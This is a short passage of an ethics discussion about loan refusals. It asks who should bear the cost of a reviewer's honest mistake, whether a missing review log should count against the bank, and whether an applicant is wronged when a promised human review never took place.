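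Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. When Ruth makes an honest mistake, either the man or the bank has to bear the cost. People who think that only the careless should pay will side with the bank. Others will point out that the bank can spread the cost over all its customers, while the man can't. People would also disagree about whether to presume that nobody reviewed a file whose log has vanished. That presumption will sometimes be unfair to a careful bank, but without it, an applicant who could never have kept the log himself will sometimes be treated unfairly.

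People also disagree about what the bank owed the man whom Dana correctly refused. He has no complaint if it owed him only the right answer, but he does if it told him that a person would consider his application, even though a proper review would have led to the same refusal.
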